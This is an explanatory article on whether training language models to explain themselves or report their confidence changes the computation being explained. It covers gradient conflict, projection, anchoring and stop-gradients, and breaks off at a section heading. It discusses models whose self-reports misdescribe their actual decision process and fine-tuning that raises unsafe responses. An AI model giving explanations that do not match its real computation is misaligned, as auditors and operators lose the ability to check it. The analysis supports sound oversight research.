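# Does training a model to be transparent change the computation it is meant to reveal?

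## What transparency training is, and what would count as distortion

Transparency training is a family of machine-learning methods that train a model to make its reasoning, its reliability or the grounds for its answers easier for people to check, in addition to doing its ordinary task. A model that answers questions may also learn to name the part of the question that influenced its answer, write out steps a reader can follow, or give the probability that each answer is right. Developers want this because the inner workings of a large network are hard to read directly, and because language models often give convincing justifications for answers that a hidden bias or shortcut produced. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem of these misleading justifications.

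However, training changes the model. If the same weights produce both the answer and the account of it, training for a better account may change how the model reaches the answer. People may then read about a different computation from the one they wanted to see.

### Weights, heads and adapters

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, stay the same for every input, while the intermediate results, called activations, change with the input. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) write this process as x → h → y, where x is the input, h the hidden representations and y the output. The main computation is the path through h by which the model produces its output on the task it is mainly trained to do.

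Training sets a network's weights using a loss, a formula that assigns high numbers to bad outputs and low numbers to good ones. Suppose a network predicts the probability that a borrower will repay, and the borrower does repay. Under the common logarithmic loss, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a prediction of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.61. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this step many thousands of times. Reinforcement learning, which several of the studies use, raises a reward instead of lowering a loss. An ordinary loss scores only outputs, so two different computations that produce equally good outputs get the same score.

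Many networks divide into a backbone and one or more heads. The backbone is the large shared part that does the main computation, and a head is a small set of added weights that turns the backbone's activations into one kind of output. A lender's network might have one head that predicts the probability of repayment and another that identifies the factor that most influenced the prediction. Large language models often lack this division. The same network generates the answer and then the explanation in one stream of text, so nearly every weight is used for both.

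An adapter is a small set of weights that engineers add to a finished model to modify it. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), multiplies two thin tables of weights together and adds the result to a large table in the model. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million in total, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 needs only 65,536. The original weights don't change, so switching the adapter off restores the original model.

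### The joint objective

Co-training for transparency means training the same weights on the main task and on an auxiliary objective that should make the model easier to understand or check. The usual way is to add the two losses:

total loss = main loss + λ × transparency loss

The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight training gives, relative to the main loss, to improving the report, meaning whatever the model says about its own main computation. When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. The larger λ is, the more a gradient step can increase the main loss to achieve a given improvement in the report.

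The transparency loss has three common forms. In self-explanation, the model states which factors decided its answer, and training rewards statements that match the results of an experiment on those factors. For example, Cheah's group inserts a word into a question and rewards the model for mentioning that word exactly when the insertion changed the decision. In legible reasoning, the model writes a solution that a person or a weaker model can check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward that combines correctness with a smaller model's acceptance of the solution. In honesty or confidence reports, the model admits faults or states how likely it is to be right, and training penalises statements that the facts contradict.

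Training a model to report its confidence is the clearest example of this sum. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train a language model on the reward c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states. The first term is the main task, the second is the transparency term, and λ is 1. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.2 earns −0.04.

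These forms of transparency provide different information. A confidence score estimates whether an answer is correct. The standard test is calibration, which Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, describe as the alignment between predicted confidence and the observed rate of correct answers. A model could pass that test by learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, without the score showing how it reached a particular answer. Kirchner and colleagues point out that a legible solution lets a reader verify the result whatever process produced it, and that legibility and explainability can each exist without the other. Only self-explanation aims to describe the main computation. The correct description depends on the individual model. As Cheah and colleagues note, a word that influences one model may be irrelevant to another, so nobody can write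 one set of correct explanations and reuse it for other models or later stages of training.

Some objectives apply the weight to a different term. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss in which the explanation term is unweighted and λ multiplies a penalty for departing from the model's earlier answers, so the main task enters the loss only through that penalty.

A more radical design makes the report a stage of the main computation. A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-readable concepts between the backbone and the output. It needs two losses, one that matches the concepts to labels and one that scores the final prediction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) builds such a layer into a language model and trains it from the start, so there is no earlier, opaque version of the model for the training to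 distort. The concern is instead that the model could learn a shortcut through the unlabelled channel that designs of this type usually add for whatever the named concepts miss.

### Four kinds of distortion

Co-training can go wrong in four ways. Accuracy loss means the model does worse on its main task. Behavioural drift means it gives different answers, whether or not they are worse. Internal change means it gives the same answers but computes them differently. Misdescription means the model's report does not match its own computation.

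An invented case shows how they differ. A lender has a network that takes as input an applicant's income, debts, repayment record, postcode and the bank branch where they applied. Certain postcodes were associated with default in the lender's past data, and the network has learned a shortcut of deciding borderline cases by postcode. The lender now co-trains the network to name the deciding factor and runs it on 1,000 old applications whose outcomes are known. Here are four possible results.

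| Version | Correct, of 1,000 | Answers changed | What decides borderline cases | What the report names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 900 | – | postcode | (no report) |
| Accuracy loss | 870 | 30 | postcode | postcode |
| Behavioural drift | 900 | 40 | postcode | postcode |
| Internal change | 900 | 0 | branch | branch |
| Misdescription | 900 | 0 | postcode | income |

With accuracy loss, the network still relies on the postcode and reports this, but its estimates are cruder and 30 decisions that were right are now wrong. Accuracy loss overlaps with drift, since accuracy on a fixed set of applications cannot fall unless some answers change. Drift, however, can occur without accuracy loss. In the drift row, 20 wrong answers became right and 20 right ones became wrong, so a lender who watches only the accuracy figure would not notice that some applicants now get wrong decisions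 they would not have got before.

With internal change, the network now uses the branch instead of the postcode as its shortcut. Most people apply at a branch near home, so the branch can stand in for the postcode, and the two give identical decisions on these 1,000 applications. The report names the branch, which is accurate for the network as it now is. In the misdescription row, the backbone has not changed, so the network still uses the postcode. But the lender took its training explanations from loan officers' notes, which cite income, and the network has learned to cite income too.

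There is some evidence of this third kind in real models. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) collects ways in which equally accurate models can differ. It cites two credit-scoring models that make the same prediction on every data point, although the explanation for one cites gender and the explanation for the other cites income and tax payments. The differing explanations don't settle whether the computations differ or one explanation is wrong, so internal change and misdescription need separate tests. The paper also cautions that two models with the "same answers" on the available data must still disagree on some possible input if they draw the line between approval and refusal differently. In the lender example, an applicant from a marked-down postcode who applies at a city-centre branch would reveal that the shortcut had moved.

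A model's internal computation can change even if its outputs all stay the same. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and the other by ordinary gradient training. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Although the pictures match, the activation patterns inside the two networks are radically different.

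How different two computations are also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, which is addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock face, and found that small changes in settings or starting weights could lead to qualitatively different algorithms. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents evidence that both types of network carry out one abstract procedure despite their low-level differences. For transparency, the useful level of detail is probably the one the report uses. If the loan network still relies on the postcode after training but does so through different neurons, a report that names the postcode is also true of the original network, whereas a report that describes individual neurons is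 not.

### Two comparisons

Accuracy loss, drift and internal change are differences between the co-trained model and the model that would have existed without the extra objective, while misdescription is a mismatch between the report and the co-trained model itself. Discussions of transparency training often ask whether training "distorts" the model without separating these two comparisons, which can give different answers.

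The first comparison needs a twin, which is a model with the same data and the same amount of training but with λ at zero. One twin is not enough, because ordinary runs also differ from one another, and researchers have to know by how much before they can attribute a gap to the extra objective. Black and colleagues list random starting values among the causes of these differences, and the modular-addition networks are an example. When co-training starts from a finished model, that model is a convenient twin, but the comparison is slightly unfair if main-task training continued during co-training, since that alone would have changed the model.

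The second comparison needs only the co-trained model and a test of whether its report is faithful, meaning it matches what produced the output. The usual test for self-explanation is counterfactual. In the loan case, an experimenter changes only the postcode and checks whether the decision changes when, according to the report, it should. Such a test detects which inputs matter but not the steps between input and output.

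An operator who deploys the co-trained model needs the second comparison, because that model makes every decision applicants receive, and what its twin would have done affects nobody. The operator will also care about accuracy loss, but the change described in the internal-change row doesn't make the report less trustworthy, because the report names the branch that makes the decision.

Suppose instead that a regulator asks why the original network refused certain applicants last year, and the lender trains a copy to explain itself and passes on the copy's explanations. "Branch" is now a false answer, even if it is true of the copy. An auditor in this case needs the first comparison, because a report that is true of the copy is evidence about the original only to the extent that the two compute alike. Similar behaviour is only weak evidence that they do. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026)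 examines 61 models that researchers trained to have known quirks, and finds that models with the same quirk at the same strength can differ substantially in how well interpretability tools work on them, depending on the training objective. An auditor can also score the explanations directly against the original, as Li and colleagues do. They hold the target model fixed and train only the explainer, and they acknowledge that the result is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, since the explainer has changed.

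Guo and colleagues measure both targets in one experiment. They ask the trained model how its answer would change if a cue were removed from the question, then score the reply against the original model's behaviour (the Orig score) and against the trained model's current behaviour (the Self score).

### The argument for distortion

The case that co-training defeats its own purpose has three premises and a conclusion:

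1. The main task and the report share weights.
2. Training the report moves those weights in ways that matter to the main task.
3. Nothing in the training restores the original computation.
4. The report therefore describes either the old model, which is no longer the one in use, or a new model that the work of describing has reshaped.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the harm depends on which model the report describes. A report that describes the old model misdescribes the current one, which is a problem for the operator. If the report describes the reshaped model instead, the operator has a faithful report and only the auditor has lost something. The argument also omits the possibility that a report fits neither model, as when the loan network cites income because the loan officers did.

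Most of premise 1 can be checked by reading the training design. The premise holds if the transparency loss updates the backbone, but not if the loss trains only a reader on a frozen backbone or an adapter that is active only during the report. Even when the answer and the report use the same weights, separate computations within the model could produce them. Experimenters can test this by altering activations inside the model and checking whether the answer and the report change together.

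Premise 2 is a causal claim, so testing it requires the first comparison, which compares the trained model with its matched twins on main-task accuracy, the share of changed answers, and the factors that decide the answers. Testing several values of λ gives stronger evidence than testing one, because an effect of the extra objective should usually grow with its weight, λ. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility of such trade-offs for honesty training in shared weights. Gradient conflict, in which a training step that improves one objective worsens the other, could cause them, but a conflict at one step does not establish what the finished model has lost.

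The main loss pulls the model towards good answers and an anchor pulls it towards its old answers, but neither measures the steps in between. They can therefore limit drops in accuracy and drift without ruling out internal change. A good test of premise 3 would be to look inside models whose answers an anchor has kept in place, and to try them on unusual inputs that the anchor never covered.

Making the choice described in the conclusion requires scoring the same report against both the old model and the current one. Only cases where the two models behave differently can distinguish the readings, because when they behave alike, a report that fits one also fits the other. The better an anchor keeps the current model's behavior close to the old model's, the fewer of these cases there are.

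## How an extra objective reaches the main computation

A transparency loss reaches the main computation through backpropagation, which calculates the gradient. Backpropagation starts at the output that the loss scores and works backwards, layer by layer, to find how each weight affected the error. If the lender's network outputs the wrong deciding factor, the correction starts at the report head and passes back through the head's input activations to the backbone weights that produced them, which also produce the loan decision.

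An extra objective's effect on the main task depends on how closely the gradients of the two objectives align. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) studies networks trained on both labels and a weighted explanation loss, and warns that the two gradients may pull the model into a poor compromise. Ma and colleagues identify this kind of conflict between accuracy and calibration.

### The first-order effect of one joint step

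Let g be the gradient of the main loss, a the gradient of the transparency loss, and η (eta) the step size. A joint step moves the shared weights θ to

θ′ = θ − η(g + λa)

Over a small enough step, a loss behaves almost like a tilted plane. Its change is then the sum, over all weights, of the slope for that weight times the distance the weight moves. That sum is a dot product:

change in main loss ≈ −η g · (g + λa) = −η(|g|² + λ g · a)

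The term |g|² is the progress on the main task without the transparency objective, and λ g · a is what that objective adds or takes away. When the dot product g · a is negative, the gradients are said to conflict. Researchers usually report the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths. It has the same sign as the dot product and lies between −1 and 1.

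Take a model with only two shared weights, where g = (3, 1) and a = (−2, 2). The objectives disagree about the first weight and agree about the second. The dot product is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 2 = −4, and the cosine is about −0.45. Since |g|² = 10, progress on the main task per unit of step size is

10 − 4λ

At λ = 1, the main task's progress per step is 6, which is 40% less than without the extra objective. At λ = 2.5 the progress is zero, and above that each step increases the main loss even though it is still part of the sum.

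The same calculation for the transparency loss gives 8λ − 4, which is 4 at λ = 1. The joint step therefore improves both objectives even though their gradients conflict, as it does for any λ between 0.5 and 2.5. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) accept that conflicting gradients do no harm by themselves, but expect damage when conflict coincides with a large difference in gradient size and with strong curvature. Size matters because a larger transparency gradient acts like a larger λ. If the transparency gradient were (−20, 20), the main loss would increase at a rate of 30 at λ = 1.

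### Internal change without conflict

An engineer can remove the conflict by subtracting from the transparency gradient its component along the main gradient:

a′ = a − (a · g / |g|²) g = (−2, 2) + 0.4 × (3, 1) = (−0.8, 2.4)

The dot product of a′ with g is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0, so main-task progress returns to 10 for any value of λ. To first order, the transparency objective no longer affects the main loss, but it still changes both weights, and a′ is 89% as long as the original gradient.

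A simplified version of the lender's network shows what such a movement can do. Suppose it scores risk as w₁ × postcode + w₂ × branch, where each input is 1 for a marked-down area and 0 otherwise. In the training data everyone applies at a local branch, so the two inputs are always equal and the score depends only on w₁ + w₂. The main gradient must therefore have two equal entries, (c, c). Suppose also that the report head can identify the branch more easily than the postcode, which gives a transparency gradient of (1, −1). The dot product of the two gradients is c − c = 0.

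If the weights start at (0.8, 0), each transparency step of size 0.1 moves 0.1 from the postcode weight to the branch weight. After eight steps they are (0, 0.8). Every score in the training data is unchanged, but the scores now depend on the branch instead of the postcode. This is the internal change from the earlier table, and it happened without gradient conflict at any step. The absence of conflict rules out an immediate loss of accuracy, to first order, but not internal change.

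This matters most when co-training starts from a finished model. Training has already brought the main loss close to a minimum, where g is nearly zero, so almost any transparency step has a negligible first-order effect on that loss. Curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes, is then what protects the main task. Where the loss curves steeply upwards, moving away from the minimum soon raises it, and the main gradient grows and opposes the move. In flat directions, such as the trade between postcode and branch, the main gradient stays near zero and does not oppose the transparency step.

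Curvature can also make an apparently harmless step raise the main loss. In the two-weight example, a step of size 0.1 with the projected gradient should lower the main loss by 1 to first order. If the main loss has a curvature of 50 along a′ and none along g, the second-order term adds ½ × 0.1² × 50 × 6.4 = 1.6, so the loss rises by 0.6. Smaller steps reduce this problem because the first-order gain shrinks in proportion to the step size, while the curvature term shrinks with its square.

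### Conflict measured in language models

In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured gradient conflict when a company fine-tunes its language model on a customer's data while trying to keep the model safe. Some of the customer's examples pair harmful requests with compliant answers. They calculated one gradient from the customer's data and another from trusted safety examples, and varied the harmful share of the customer's data. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 with no harmful examples, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, −0.09 at half, −0.13 at three quarters and −0.16 when all of it was harmful.

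Even cosines this small can indicate conflict, because two random directions among a million weights typically have a cosine within about 0.001 of zero. Noise also makes the measured conflict look weaker, since random errors lengthen each gradient without adding consistently to the dot product. A weak conflict can still matter over a whole training run. When the group simply mixed safety examples into the customer's data, the share of unsafe responses rose from 3.1% with 5% harmful data to 37.5% with 25%, even though the cosine at 25% was only −0.05.

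The customer's gradient and the safety gradient came from different examples, so the cosine between them partly reflects differences in the data. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) finds that, in networks that predict properties of molecules, cosines become a worse guide to how tasks are related as the tasks share fewer examples. Studies of transparency training can often avoid this problem, because the answer and the report usually concern the same question. Different data may also contribute to the much stronger conflict in *Routing Is Not Enough* (2026), which reports a cosine of −0.42 between computer code and medical or mathematical text within one shared adapter of the language model OLMoE-1B-7B.

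Other pairs of objectives show almost no conflict but still affect each other. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, studied Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, as it answered questions using a search engine. They first compared six versions of the model, including some that learned only one skill and some that combined separately trained models. On most questions, training both skills together did worse than would be expected from their separate effects. To find out why, the group sampled 16 attempts at each question and, with the weights fixed, calculated separate gradients for the reasoning text and the search queries. The two gradients were nearly at right angles.

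Their explanation is that the joint update is a compromise between two directions. The first-order formula supports only part of this, because adding a gradient at right angles to the main task's gradient doesn't slow the main task unless the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also limits the length of the whole step. With such a limit, two tasks with equally long gradients at right angles would each make about 71% of the progress they would make alone. That would slow training, but the group trained its models to convergence, so slower progress is probably only part of the explanation, and curvature may be another part.

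Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, compared the complete weight changes that training on mathematics, science, logic and coding made to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After reinforcement learning, the changes for different subjects had cosines of around 0.00001, meaning they were almost at right angles. Even so, training on mathematics alone raised science accuracy from 34.9% to 42.5%, so weight changes at right angles don't keep two abilities separate. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers, produced changes more than 100 times larger that overlapped much more between subjects. When developers train a model to report on its computation, the training method may therefore matter as much as what they train the reports to contain.

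### Changing the weight or the gradient

The simplest remedy is to lower λ. In the two-weight example, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 raises main-task progress from 6 to 8 but yields no progress on the transparency loss. A lower λ also slows internal change without necessarily preventing it. At a tenth of the weight, the lender's network would need 80 steps instead of eight to swap the postcode for the branch, and the main loss would not counteract any of them.

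Gradient projection removes the conflicting component, as in the calculation of a′. That version is one-sided because it changes only the transparency gradient. Yi and colleagues also use a one-sided rule, but theirs leaves the safety gradient unchanged. Yu and colleagues use a symmetric method. When two gradients conflict, it projects each one off the original version of the other and adds the results. In the example, the main gradient (3, 1) becomes (2, 2), the transparency gradient becomes (−0.8, 2.4), and main-task progress is 8 instead of 10. The symmetric method is sensible when both tasks matter equally. A developer who wants to add reports without disturbing an existing model has more reason to use the one-sided rule that protects the main gradient.

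Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, assume that only the main task matters. Their method, often called gating, uses the auxiliary gradient when its cosine with the main gradient is zero or positive, and otherwise drops it for that step. In their example, the main loss is (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss is θ². At θ = −20, both losses fall as θ increases, so the auxiliary gradient helps. At θ = 5, the main loss falls as θ increases but the auxiliary loss rises, so the method drops the auxiliary gradient. *GTA* (2025) applies a similar rule to language models that classify text, and keeps only the reinforcement-learning gradient when it conflicts with the supervised one.

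The table gives the first-order results for g = (3, 1) and a = (−2, 2), per unit of step size.

| Method | Combined gradient | Main-task progress | Transparency progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, λ = 1 | (1, 3) | 6 | 4 |
| Plain sum, λ = 0.5 | (2, 2) | 8 | 0 |
| One-sided projection, λ = 1 | (2.2, 3.4) | 10 | 2.4 |
| Symmetric projection, λ = 1 | (1.2, 4.4) | 8 | 6.4 |
| Gating | (3, 1) | 10 | −4 |

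Symmetric projection seems to beat the plain sum on both objectives, but its step is 44% longer, which accounts for much of the difference. This may bear on a wider dispute about whether such methods are worth using. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites large-scale studies in which ordinary training did as well as specialised multi-task methods once researchers had tuned the task weights.

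Neither projection nor gating prevents internal change. In the lender's network the cosine is exactly zero, so projection leaves the transparency gradient unchanged and the gate lets it through. Du and colleagues also describe a variant that multiplies the auxiliary gradient by the cosine. This would block the swap, but it would also block most of the report's training whenever the two gradients are nearly at right angles, as they were for reasoning and search queries. Du and colleagues prove that their method reaches a local minimum of the main loss if the steps are small enough, but not which one. In the lender's network, every pair of weights with the best sum is a minimum, whether the network uses the postcode or the branch.

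A cosine also summarizes all the weights at one moment. The gradients (3, 1) and (2, −1) have a positive dot product of 5 but opposite signs for the second weight, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* finds many such opposite signs between gradients whose cosines are consistently positive. Conflict can change during training too, and a gate may be slow to react. In one of Du's image-recognition experiments, where the auxiliary task was unhelpful, the method began to block it only at around step 15,000. The researchers suggest that noisy estimates of the cosine were partly responsible.

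### What the optimizer does to a corrected gradient

The calculations so far assume that the weights move exactly along the combined gradient. But most language-model training uses Adam, an optimizer that keeps a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, and divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Both operations happen after projection and can undo it.

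Suppose the second weight's gradients have typically been four times as large as the first's. Adam then shrinks the second component of the projected gradient relative to the first, and (−0.8, 2.4) becomes (−0.8, 0.6). Its dot product with the main gradient is now −1.8, so the two gradients conflict again. *MAdam* (2026) derives the general result and constructs a two-task problem in which Adam's rescaling makes a loss rise when the combined gradient should have lowered it. The rescaling can also weaken the effect of λ. If almost all of a weight's gradient comes from the transparency loss, halving λ halves both the gradient and its typical size, so the step hardly changes.

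Momentum causes a different error by carrying old gradients into the current step. *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) finds that the running average lags furthest behind when conflicts are severe and the combined gradient changes quickly.

How often this matters in practice seems to vary. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) tested a method that guarantees some progress on a secondary objective at every step, before the optimizer acts. In image classifiers trained with Adam, the actual step still pointed toward progress on that objective 92.3% to 99.8% of the time. With momentum but without Adam's rescaling, the rate was close to chance. A developer who relies on projection should measure the dot product with the actual weight change as well as with the gradient.

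### Anchoring the outputs

An output anchor penalizes a model for departing from its original outputs. *GrACE* (2025), which trains a language model to give its confidence through a special token, uses a simple version. Training on confidence alone would reduce the model's general performance, so *GrACE* adds a loss that trains the model to reproduce its original answers, leaving out the confidence token.

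Yi and colleagues use a more detailed anchor. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and penalise the new model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the lender's original network gave refusal a probability of 0.7 and the new one gives it 0.9, the decision is the same but the penalty is about 0.15, so this kind of anchor can detect drift before any answer changes. Combined with projection, the anchor held unsafe responses to 4.2% at the mixture where simple mixing gave 37.5%, although that comparison doesn't separate the anchor's effect from projection's.

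An anchor works differently from projection. When training starts, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The anchor therefore has no effect until the outputs have changed, which is after the first step at the earliest. It also acts only on the inputs that the developer includes, so the choice of inputs determines which internal changes it can detect. In the lender's network, the swap from postcode to branch leaves every output in the training data unchanged, so an anchor on that data would not penalize it. The anchor would penalize the swap if the developer added invented applicants who live in one kind of area and apply in another.

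### Blocking the signal

A stop-gradient prevents the transparency loss from reaching the backbone. *FineART* (2026) defines it as an operation that returns its input unchanged when the network runs but counts as a constant when training calculates gradients. With a stop-gradient between the backbone and the report head, the head still reads the same activations, but backpropagation from the report's errors stops there, so the transparency loss trains only the head.

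In *Wiring Matters*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They added a head that marks where on the image the gripper should next make contact. The resulting map is similar to a report because a person could use it to see where the robot is about to act, but its training labels come from demonstrations, not from the model's own behaviour. Without the head, the robot succeeded in 93.1% of trials. When the head's gradient could reach the backbone, success fell to 85.5%, and on a set of tasks that depend heavily on understanding the instruction, it fell from 90.6% to 62.0%. Four versions with a stop-gradient scored between 93.6% and 96.2%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the 85.5% comes from a preliminary configuration, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

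An and colleagues stress that a stop-gradient "is not a freeze", because the backbone continues to learn from the main loss. If nothing in the main computation uses the head, the backbone receives the same gradients as it would without the head, apart from incidental links such as a shared limit on gradient size. But in the robot model, the part that chooses actions also takes the head's internal features as input. In preliminary experiments with a strong connection between the two, setting those features to zero after training cut success on the instruction tasks by 28 points. The main loss had trained the robot to depend on the head, so the computation changed even though gradients from the head's own loss never reached the backbone.

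A stop-gradient prevents the backbone from learning to make the report easier to produce. This can be a serious limitation. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) added a new action module to a model pretrained on images and text. With the pretrained weights frozen, the success rate was 0%, because the model had never learned from robot data and its activations lacked what the module needed. They solved this by training the backbone on a separate task, predicting robot actions as tokens, while still blocking the module's gradient. A report head behind a stop-gradient can likewise use only information that the main task has already led the backbone to represent.

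## When learning two tasks together makes one worse

Blocking the transparency gradient is worthwhile only if letting it through would do harm. Most evidence on that harm comes from multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks at once. Negative transfer means that a model does worse on one task because it learned another alongside it, and positive transfer means that it does better. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) points out that other fields use "negative transfer" differently. In continual learning, for example, where a model learns tasks one after another, it can also mean forgetting an earlier task.

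Both terms imply a comparison with a model trained on the main task alone, with the same compute and equally careful tuning. "The same compute" can be hard to define. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained on one language with models trained on two languages in equal shares. Its transfer score is zero when the two-language model needs exactly twice as much text to reach the same loss, because both models have then read the same amount of text in the main language. Co-training for transparency usually adds a report to examples the model would see anyway, so equal main-task data is a natural standard there too, with the extra training time counted separately.

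Caruana (1997) argued in *Multitask Learning* that training a network on related tasks together helps it form a better shared representation. In earlier experiments on road following and object recognition, Caruana had found that learning several tasks at once improved performance on new examples by 10–40%. The benefit came from adding the tasks' error gradients at the shared layer, which is also how a transparency loss can interfere with the main task.

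In the lender's network, adding a second output that predicts next year's income might lead the backbone to use employment details that also help predict repayment. This kind of positive transfer is probably weaker for self-explanation, because a label that names the factor behind the network's own decision adds no new information about the applicants, whereas the income figures do. Confidence training is somewhere in between, since its labels depend on the right answers, but the main task normally uses those answers already.

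### Which tasks help each other

Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, trained a network on each combination of five vision tasks: labelling objects, estimating depth, estimating the direction each surface faces, finding keypoints, and finding edges. The images, about four million in total, came from 3D scans of around 600 buildings. They ran the experiment first with a small network, then with a larger one, and then with the larger one on only 5% of the data.

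The choice of baseline made a large difference. In the small network, learning two tasks together gave an average loss 7.56% worse than two separate networks of the same size, but only 1.15% worse than two half-size networks, which together use as much compute as the shared one. With five tasks, the loss was 19.00% worse than with separate full-size networks and 0.34% better than with separate networks that matched the shared one in total compute. Standley's group wanted to save computing time in applications such as robotics, so equal total compute made sense for them. A developer who adds a report would otherwise have run the full-size model on the main task alone, so the comparison with full-size networks is the relevant one.

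The next table uses the equal-compute baseline. Each of the ten task pairs gives two results, one for each task's effect on the other. The medians and counts are calculated from the individual results the group published.

| Setting | Mean change | Median change | Harmful effects, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, all data | −1.15% | +1.37% | 9 |
| Larger network, all data | +13.54% | +1.45% | 8 |
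| Larger network, 5% of data | +2.6% | −3.2% | 12 |

In the larger network, mean transfer changed from negative to strongly positive, mostly because of a few results. Adding surface directions as a second task improved keypoint detection by 89% and edge detection by 72%. The median hardly changed, and nearly as many effects were harmful as in the smaller network. The low-data result is also surprising, because researchers often assume that sharing helps most when data is scarce.

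Transfer was often one-sided. Learning surface direction improved the other task in 15 of the 16 models that included it, but performance on surface direction itself usually got worse. A study of transparency training should therefore measure the effect on the main task separately, since averaging over the main task and the report could hide a loss on the main task. The correlation between the pairwise effects in the small and larger networks was only 0.08, so a pilot study on a small model may not show whether adding a report would harm a large one.

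Standley and colleagues gave every loss equal weight and did not search for better training settings. In the small network, edge detection did 35% worse when trained with object labelling, and better settings might have made that drop smaller.

### How much of the cost is poor tuning

Two studies from 2022 tested whether gradient projection and other special multi-task methods do better than simply adding the losses. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared special methods with the plain sum, giving every loss a weight of one, on three sets of images and on simulated robot tasks. They combined the sum with ordinary regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. No special method consistently beat the sum. Earlier work had found that Yu and colleagues' projection method was better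 on the robot tasks, but that advantage disappeared once Kurin's group stabilised training for the plain sum. With 50 robot tasks, the sum took about 15 hours to train, while projection took more than a week.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods work partly by reducing overfitting, which other techniques can also do with less compute. They accept that the plain sum may do worse in some settings.

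Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the task weights instead. They trained 54 models to translate English into French and Chinese, one for each combination of nine weightings and six learning rates. The best models form a trade-off curve, along which a model can improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. The special methods produced models on this curve but none beyond it. For French and Romanian, a weighting of about 30 to 70 beat all the special methods on both languages.

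The group also measured how misleading light tuning can be. They simulated researchers who try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. The best result varied six to seven times as much across different choices of the three rates as it did across random seeds at one good setting. On a standard set of celebrity photographs, published error rates for a single method range from 8.25% to 10.82%. In the group's own tests, the plain weighted sum and two special methods all had error rates between 9.23% and 9.53%.

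A reported drop in accuracy from transparency training may therefore come from a poor choice of λ or learning rate. If engineers spend months tuning a model for its main task and then add a transparency loss without changing the other settings, part of any drop will reflect the unequal tuning. Researchers can also underestimate the drop if they tune the co-trained model carefully and neglect its twin. Training several twins with different random seeds does not reveal either problem. Researchers would need to retune the learning rate for each value of λ and give the twin as many tuning attempts.

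However, neither study shows that joint training has no downside, since both mainly compare ways of training jointly. In the French and Chinese experiment, tuning the task weights changed which point on the trade-off curve the model reached but did not remove the trade-off. Increasing the model from 120 million to 187 million parameters improved the whole curve. The researchers had deliberately started with a small model to make interference worse, so the size of this gain may be unusual.

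The dispute over special methods continues. *AutoScale* (2025) accepts that weighted sums do as well as these methods in practice, but notes that weighted sums cannot reach every possible trade-off in theory and that finding good weights normally takes many training runs. In *SIMS*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that a method insensitive to the relative scale of the losses consistently outperforms existing ways of combining them.

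A trade-off curve is harder to interpret when one task is self-explanation. Translation models can all be tested on the same sentences with the same correct answers, but the correct explanation of a decision depends on the model that made it, so the correct answers change with λ. If co-training led the lender's network to decide every case by postcode, a head that always answered "postcode" would have a perfect score. The curve would show better reports, but only because the network had become easier to describe. Also measuring how far the network's decisions have moved from its twin's would help to detect this.

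### New heads on frozen and trainable backbones

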